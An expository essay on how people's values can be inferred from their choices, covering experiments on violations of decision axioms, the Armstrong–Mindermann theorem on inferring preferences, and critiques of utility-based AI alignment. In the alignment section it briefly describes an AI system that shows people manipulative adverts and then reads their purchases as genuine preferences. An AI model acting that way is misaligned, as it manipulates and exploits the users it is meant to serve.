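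It is hard to think of anything a person could value that would make the first gamble preferable. Yet students changed nothing in about half of their conflicts with dominance, and in another fifth they dropped the axiom. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) report in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* that such violations persist even after training in splitting gambles. So someone can stand by a choice simply because she still doesn't see what is wrong with it.

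A person who leaves a conflict alone may also be tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31 percent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at their last. In a version that charged students $1 for declining a rule, which led to more conflicts, they left 33 percent alone at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

### Giving people a reason to break the axioms

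Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's original experiment had favoured the axioms. The bad rules might have made the axioms look good by comparison, and the gambles gave people no obvious reason to break an axiom on purpose. Humphrey and Kruse had already objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck analysed revisions only by people who had accepted an axiom, which left out those most likely to reject it deliberately. Their own follow-up study in 2025 again found that people often stick with choices that violate an axiom.

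The new experiment therefore had no control rules. It called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because German students might feel obliged to follow a "rule". Each person reviewed all her choices relating to an axiom together, including those that already obeyed it, and everyone did so whether or not she had accepted the assistant. The gambles also showed what each option would pay on the same draw of a number from 1 to 100, so that people could see what they might miss. Here is one pair:

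| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 percent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent, so the first dominates. Its average payoff is €9.78, compared with €9.42. But anyone who takes the first gamble has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30, whereas someone who takes the second can miss out on at most €21.

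Suppose that regret grows faster than the amount missed, so that missing €9 feels like losing €0.81, missing €21 like losing €4.41 and missing €30 like losing €9. The first gamble is then worth

9.78 − 0.18 × 0.81 − 0.20 × 9 = €7.83

and the second is worth

9.42 − 0.20 × 4.41 − 0.42 × 0.81 = €8.20

so she prefers the second. She would still just prefer it if all three regrets were half as strong. This is far less regret than the Allais choices require. If regret were simply proportional to the amount missed, however, she would take the first gamble.

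### The same violations, counted as intentional

The main experiment had 237 participants, mostly students in Bonn, and covered four axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if in the end the person accepted the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she declined the axiom and still broke it.

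Testing 237 people on four axioms gave 948 cases to classify. In 59 percent, the person never broke the axiom, and 16 percent were ambiguous. In the remaining quarter, about 70 percent of violations were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results suggest roughly the reverse.

Herweg and colleagues could also classify a little under half of the participants individually. Of these, about 24 percent never broke an axiom, 24 percent broke axioms only by mistake, and 52 percent broke at least one axiom intentionally and none by mistake. That last group included only 55 of the 237 people who took part.

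"Intentional" may be too strong for some violations. In about 71 percent of these cases, the person had declined the assistant at the start and never accepted it later. Somebody who declined every assistant, broke some axioms and clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as breaking those axioms on purpose. A person may also decline an assistant without rejecting the axiom because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule but expects to follow it anyway has little reason to accept help.

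A further test with 112 people makes the word "intentional" look even less apt. It listed only the prizes and odds, as in the original experiment, so nobody could tell what the other gamble would have paid. Nobody broke stochastic dominance. But of the violations of transitivity and branch independence that could be clearly classified, 83 and 87 percent respectively were still classed as intentional, though people no longer had any information about what they might regret. The two questions that tested consistency were now identical, yet 27 percent of people gave different answers at least once, and 71 percent of the clear cases were classed as intentional. These people may have been close to indifferent, or may have liked to vary their answers. It seems unlikely that many of them had considered and rejected the principle of giving the same answer to the same question.

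### Where the disagreement comes from

The table compares how many people accepted each axiom in the two experiments. The last two columns give the share of clear violations in Bonn that were intentional, first for everyone and then only for people who had accepted the axiom at the start.

| Axiom | Accepted, Ohio | Accepted, Bonn | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, accepted at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
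| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement is about whom to count. Leaving out people who had declined the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. But this ignores the people most likely to object to an axiom, while including them tends to count their inaction as an objection.

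The control rules may explain some of the difference in how many people accepted the axioms. Transitivity is the best comparison because both experiments drew it the same way, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower in Bonn. But the experiments also differed in wording, language and students, and neither team ran its experiment both with and without the control rules. The larger gaps for consistency and branch independence are harder to interpret because Herweg and colleagues drew those axioms differently.

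The choice of axioms and gambles matters too. Herweg and colleagues didn't test irrelevant alternatives or independence. People in Ohio had been very willing to correct themselves on the first but not the second. For stochastic dominance, the Ohio gambles work like an optical illusion, so most people who see through them should want to change their answer, whereas in the Bonn gambles, people have a reason to choose the worse odds. But it seems to have made little difference how clearly the screen showed what people might miss, since describing the draws in words instead of a table gave similar results.

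Branch independence is the most important of the four axioms for expected utility theory, because it is the one the Allais choices test. In a small version of those choices in Bonn, people chose between €15 for certain and a gamble with a 50 percent chance of €15, a 30 percent chance of €24 and a 20 percent chance of nothing. They then chose again with a 50 percent chance of €15 removed from both options, which left a 50 percent chance of €15 against a 30 percent chance of €24. Even among people who had accepted the axiom, more of the clear violations were intentional than mistaken, though there were too few cases to be sure. In Ohio, nobody who violated this axiom gave it up, but there were only 22 violations, and people left 41 percent of them unchanged.

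### Second thoughts as evidence

All these experiments may put pressure on people to be consistent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to measure this pressure among 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary choices about investing for retirement. They broke independence into six steps meant to be easy to judge, and showed students pairs of choices that ought to match. They then asked whether it made sense to answer both questions the same way or differently. About half the time, the answers already matched. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session some weeks later, they revised 46 percent of the answers that conflicted but only 1.9 percent of those that matched.

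So people don't change their answers just because they can. But asking whether it makes sense to answer two questions differently is a hint, and we can't tell from the matching pairs how strong it is. Benjamin and colleagues call this kind of pressure the central limitation of every method that explains people's violations to them.

By the end of the second session, the rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. Students showed no sign of having become more or less cautious on average, though the estimates were imprecise. If their caution did not change, reflection removed much of the inconsistency without removing the caution, as we would expect if the caution were a value and the inconsistency a mistake. Students became more consistent with every axiom except one, which they broke about as often as before. Under that axiom, roughly, a choice should not depend on things that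 might have happened but didn't. The mother with one treat breaks it too if we describe her outcomes only by which child gets the treat.

Benjamin and colleagues defend reconsidered choices as closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without errors. Many philosophers use a similar standard for what is good for someone. But Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that getting closer to ideal conditions doesn't guarantee getting closer to the ideal answer. A person who has followed half of an argument for independence may be further from her considered view than before she heard it.

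There is also no general reason to trust the mother's opinion of a rule more than her opinion of a case. She would probably accept independence if she were shown it as a set of coloured circles. She might then discover that, if outcomes include only who gets the treat, the rule forbids her to prefer tossing a coin to simply choosing a child, and she would still toss the coin. It would be odd to call that a mistake just because she accepted the rule first. She may have accepted it without thinking of cases like hers, or she may accept it for outcomes that include how each child came to get the treat, in which case the coin toss doesn't violate it.

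The same is true of the person who takes the second gamble in Bonn. If "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had €30" are different outcomes for her, she can stand by her choice without rejecting stochastic dominance. We could check this by telling her she will never learn which number came up. If she then takes the first gamble, she was avoiding regret, and her utility function needs a term for it. If she still takes the second, we should show her that it has the same chance of €30 and a smaller chance of €9, and ask her again.

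## Inferring a person's values from behaviour alone

Clara vows to eat well, and that evening she orders cake. Perhaps she values cake more than health and chose what she wanted, or she values health more and gave in to temptation. She might also dislike cake and always pick the option she likes least. Nobody would take that last explanation seriously, but it fits her behaviour equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They asked whether a computer could work out what people want by watching them. In their account, behaviour results from a person's values and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, foresight, biases and weakness of will. In symbols, π = p(R), where R is a set of numbers measuring how good each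 action is in each situation, p is the planner, and π is a list of what the person would do in every situation.

### Any values fit any behaviour

The theorem is that for any behaviour and any values, some planner turns those values into that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces Clara's actual behaviour whatever values it is given. With this planner, she orders the cake whether the values we put in are a love of cake, a hatred of cake or an interest in stamps.

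More observations usually help resolve this sort of ambiguity. For example, observing one more choice could distinguish Iris, who cared about a stranger's income, from Nadia, who disliked inequality. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Clara would do in every possible situation, so further observations can't help.

Probabilities don't help unless we already have a view about planners. Suppose we start by thinking that Clara is equally likely to value cake more or health more, and that there is a 70 percent chance that she chooses well, a 29 percent chance that she eats cake whatever she values, and a 1 percent chance that she always chooses badly. She then eats cake with probability 0.99 if she values cake more and 0.30 if she values health more, so seeing her eat it raises the probability that she values cake more to 77 percent. If we had put the chance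 that she eats cake whatever she values at 90 percent and the chance that she chooses well at 9 percent, the same behaviour would have raised it only to 52 percent.

Acting cautiously does not protect a helper from serious error either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the helper does, there are values Clara's behaviour cannot rule out on which its action falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

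### Why simplicity does not help

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three pairs of values and planner that are absurd but very simple:

- Clara values nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
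- Clara values exactly what she does. In each situation her actual choice scores 1 and everything else scores 0, and her planner picks the highest score.
- Clara disvalues exactly what she does. Her actual choice scores −1 and everything else scores 0, and her planner picks the lowest score.

They call these pairs degenerate. Any pair that explains Clara's behaviour contains enough information to generate it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. A degenerate pair is that description plus a few extra lines, such as "pick the highest score", so it is close to the minimum length.

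A sensible explanation is probably longer than a degenerate pair, because it must also record which cakes were lapses and how strong the temptation was each time. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of their behaviour would have to separate how much they liked the chocolate from how much the digits influenced them. Under the usual formal version of the preference for simplicity, each extra binary digit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation that needs 20 more binary digits than a degenerate pair therefore starts out about a million times less probable, and no observation can change that ratio, because both predict the same behaviour.

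Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help us separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. One explanation of Clara's behaviour is that she values health but has a weak planner. Another is that all her values are the reverse, so she hates health, but her planner reverses them back before doing what the first planner did. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is almost as simple because it adds only two minus signs to the program.

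Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann get similar results when they also count the program's running time. Requiring the values and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures that use different pairs in different situations.

### What the theorem leaves open

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation of Clara, which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one.

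They also don't prove that sensible explanations are longer than degenerate ones. They conjecture this because judgements of rationality differ between cultures and individuals, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for making them. This suggests that sensible explanations are complex, but doesn't measure how complex. Even if the two kinds of explanation were equally long, we still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

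The ambiguity doesn't matter for prediction, because every pair that fits Clara's complete behaviour predicts the same actions. Similarly, we could treat the whole history of the universe as one physical law with no starting conditions, and our forecasts would not change. But someone who wants to help Clara has to know which part of the explanation describes her values.

The theorem also covers only behaviour, so evidence about how someone decides might tell us more about their values. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. In the first case she has estimated from the cards that she will probably win, and in the second she has judged from his confident manner that he holds something even better. If we could read her reasoning as lines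 of code, we could see whether it used the cards or his manner. For a human brain, we would first have to know which activity stands for the cards and which for Bob, and that takes assumptions too.

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable value or a typical mistake, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation.

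### Turning every mistake into a value

Some people say that apparent irrationality only shows that our model of a person's values is incomplete, but behaviour alone can't support this claim. In the pair where Clara values exactly what she does, she never makes a mistake, and anyone can be redescribed this way. Her behaviour fits the pair where she disvalues exactly what she does just as perfectly, and by that description everyone always chooses as badly as possible. Anyone who says that a missing term explains a choice therefore needs some other evidence that the term stands for a value.

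Successful prediction can provide part of that evidence, as with the mother's love of fairness, but a regular mistake is just as predictable. The students who preferred a worse gamble because $16 looked better than $3 would probably do the same tomorrow, and we could predict this by modelling them as liking gambles that look better line by line. Prediction can show that a pattern is real, but we need an assumption to tell whether it reflects a value or an error.

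The mildest assumption is that people have planners that would serve them reasonably well whatever they valued. This rules out a planner that ignores Clara's values and one that always picks the worst option, but it still allows for a competent Clara who values acting exactly as she does, so we need to assume more.

### Trusting what people say on reflection

We could ask Clara the next morning. If she says she loves cake but cares more about her health, most of us would conclude that she gave in to temptation. The experiments in which people reconsider their inconsistent choices use the same idea.

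However, the theorem also applies to what Clara says, because talking is behaviour. She may have made her vow to please her doctor and expressed regret out of politeness. To treat her words as better evidence than what she ordered, we must assume she is more sincere and clear-headed when she speaks than when she eats. That is often plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

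*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to economists who correct preferences for bias or exclude choices made in poor conditions. Somebody has to decide how much information counts as full information and which conditions are poor enough to exclude a choice, and preferences alone can't settle this. If Clara thinks best when she is rested, we should listen to her in the morning. But if she makes her morning vows out of guilt after reading a magazine, she may judge better at dinner.

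### Assuming that people economise on thinking

Resource rationality is the theory that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Of the methods available for making a choice, they use the one with the highest

expected utility of the result − cost of the thinking

Suppose comparing every dessert properly would get Clara a result 2 units better by her own standards, but the effort itself would make her 3 units worse off. She should then order her usual cake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming that people's choices take the effort of thinking into account in this way, because this could explain many biases with one principle and limit the kinds of error we attribute to people.

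The theory does rule out a Clara who always picks the worst option, because finding the worst dessert takes as much thought as finding the best, so nobody would do it to save effort. It also predicts that marking the healthiest dessert on the menu should change what Clara orders if effort is the problem, but not if she simply values cake.

The weakness is that we can't observe the effort of thinking directly. If we let it vary freely from one choice to the next, we can use it to excuse any decision. The effort of comparing desserts also doesn't explain why Clara might order the cake when she already knows which dessert is healthier. We could say that her taste for sugar was a good shortcut for ancestors who were often short of food. But Armstrong and Mindermann object that this treats evolution's goals as ours, and that working out such explanations in practice seems extremely difficult.

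Researchers have begun to jointly estimate what people value and how much effort thinking takes them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, describes a model by William Hoiles and colleagues in which people spend effort finding out about their situation before they act. Hoiles and colleagues used it to explain how people comment on YouTube videos. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the values of people who can't optimise perfectly.

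### Assuming that people make familiar errors

We could instead give Clara a planner with an error that psychologists have studied, such as discounting the near future very steeply. Suppose the cake is worth 6 to her, feeling well the next morning is worth 10, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. A week ahead, the cake is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and the good morning 10/9 = 1.11, so she vows to skip the cake. At the table, the cake is worth 6 and the good morning only 10/2 = 5, so she eats it.

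This formula explains both the vow and the lapse, which is an advantage over saying that she simply values cake. But we can't tell from the formula which of her two preferences is distorted. We have to decide that the numbers 6 and 10 are her values and that dividing by delay is an error. Someone who believes in living in the moment could decide the opposite.

As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a list of known errors is also limited by current psychology. If we leave out a bias, we will mistake its effects for values. A computer could try to learn people's biases and values together, but unless we limit what can count as a bias, the theorem still applies.

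Machine learning researchers most often assume that people's errors are random. The probability that a person chooses an option c is then proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U is the option's expected utility and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The model handles occasional mistakes well, but not persistent ones. If Clara gives in three evenings out of four, a computer using the model will infer that she prefers cake, because the model never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half.

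### When researchers can recover preferences

If we assume a particular planner, we can often infer a lot about a person's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

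Suppose first that we know only that the viewer learns well, meaning that their average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify the best option about as well as the viewer can, by assuming it is whatever the viewer chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer values the other options. For example, someone who watches only thrillers may like every genre equally or may enjoy nothing else.

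Inference works much better if the viewer's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. Suppose a diner chooses cake 60 percent of the time, fruit 30 percent and cheese 10 percent. With β = 1, the gap in utility between cake and fruit is log(60/30) = 0.69, and the gap between fruit and cheese is log(30/10) = 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate over time if the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option. Someone who makes mistakes reveals more about their values than someone who doesn't, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

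This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the Boltzmann formula is an assumption about the planner. If we make β negative, the same percentages imply that the diner likes cheese best and cake least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the formula doesn't capture limited thinking, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly how good every option is.

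Even perfectly rational people's values can be hard to infer when their choices have delayed effects. Suppose a woman climbs the stairs to her office every morning. She may value the exercise, or she may only want to be at her desk. If the building has no lift, both explanations fit. Rawat and Rust describe several assumptions that economists use to choose between such explanations. One is that some option has a known value. For instance, researchers studying readers of serialised fiction assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. Another approach is to watch the same person in two sufficiently different environments, such as before and after the building installs a lift. If she is rational in the assumed way in both, this can determine her values up to a constant.

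Rawat and Rust warn that assuming a known value is "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong forecasts when circumstances change. They also describe a formula that always fits, which sets the value of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is close to the degenerate pair in which Clara values exactly what she does.

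Researchers can sometimes work in the other direction and infer errors from known values. Axel Anderson and colleagues studied where professional tennis players aim their serves, assuming that the server wants to win the game. They could then attribute poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs about what would work. Few decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

### The dispute in AI alignment

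Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem comes from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to people's values. A common method is to fit a utility function to people's choices, such as which of two chatbot answers they prefer, and then train the system to produce whatever scores highest. If the function includes a weakness as though it were a value, the system will cater to that weakness. The system may also change people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

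Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function is an inadequate model of what a person values, so the problem would remain even without errors of inference. They argue that people's mistakes are systematic and that some of a person's values share no common scale. People also construct many preferences on the spot from reasons and broader values, so a preference for one answer over another may not exist until somebody asks for it. Finally, they point out that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

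The objection that preferences can be incomplete is easier to accommodate than the objection that they are constructed. A set of utility functions can represent someone like Thomas, who could not rank the army against the priesthood, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using vectors or ranges of utilities. But if Clara's preference depends on whether she is thinking about her health or her grandmother's birthday, a record of her choices leaves out the reasons that would let us predict what she will want next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences.

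Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, go further by proposing "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. They consider written principles little better, because words like "helpful" can mean almost anything. In one method they describe, people discuss a difficult case with a language model, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice, rather than asking for a verdict or a slogan. The method counts something as a value only if the person cares about it for more than its usefulness.

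This is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires, and stating it openly is better than hiding it in a formula. But it also decides in advance some questions about what people value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from mere tastes. Clara's pleasure in cake is a taste, and a life in which such pleasures did not count would not suit her either. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

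Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how far the field has taken up such criticism. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation. They chose the papers by searching for work that cited four influential ones, mostly about training AI on human feedback, which was bound to turn up many papers about preferences. The readers agreed with one another 84 percent of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 51 percent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The study is good evidence that researchers in this branch of alignment rarely say what they mean by values, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems work badly.

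### Utility as a working approximation

Utility functions often work in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used data from 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, including how they trade time against distance, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. In field experiments, economists have fitted such models to people who did not receive some benefit, then accurately predicted the behaviour of those who did.

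Even some critics accept this. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on an internet forum, grants that an enormously complicated utility function could model anyone, but argues that other models are more useful. It recommends a model in which a person's attention moves between the possible results until one option has gathered enough support, which explains why people in a hurry tend to stick with what they have. When a reader replied that simple utility functions predict quite well how people respond to prices, the author agreed that they can be useful in certain situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept inferring utilities in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

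The routes drivers take are fairly good evidence of what they want, because few drivers regret arriving early. A food delivery app that studied Clara's orders in the same way would forecast them accurately and learn to recommend cake. To find out whether it was helping her, its designers could let her order a week in advance or offer to hide the desserts. If she accepted the offer, most of us would conclude that she valued her health and had been giving in to temptation. Her orders would not rule out the possibility that she hates being healthy and hid the desserts by mistake. We would reject that explanation because of what we already assume about people.
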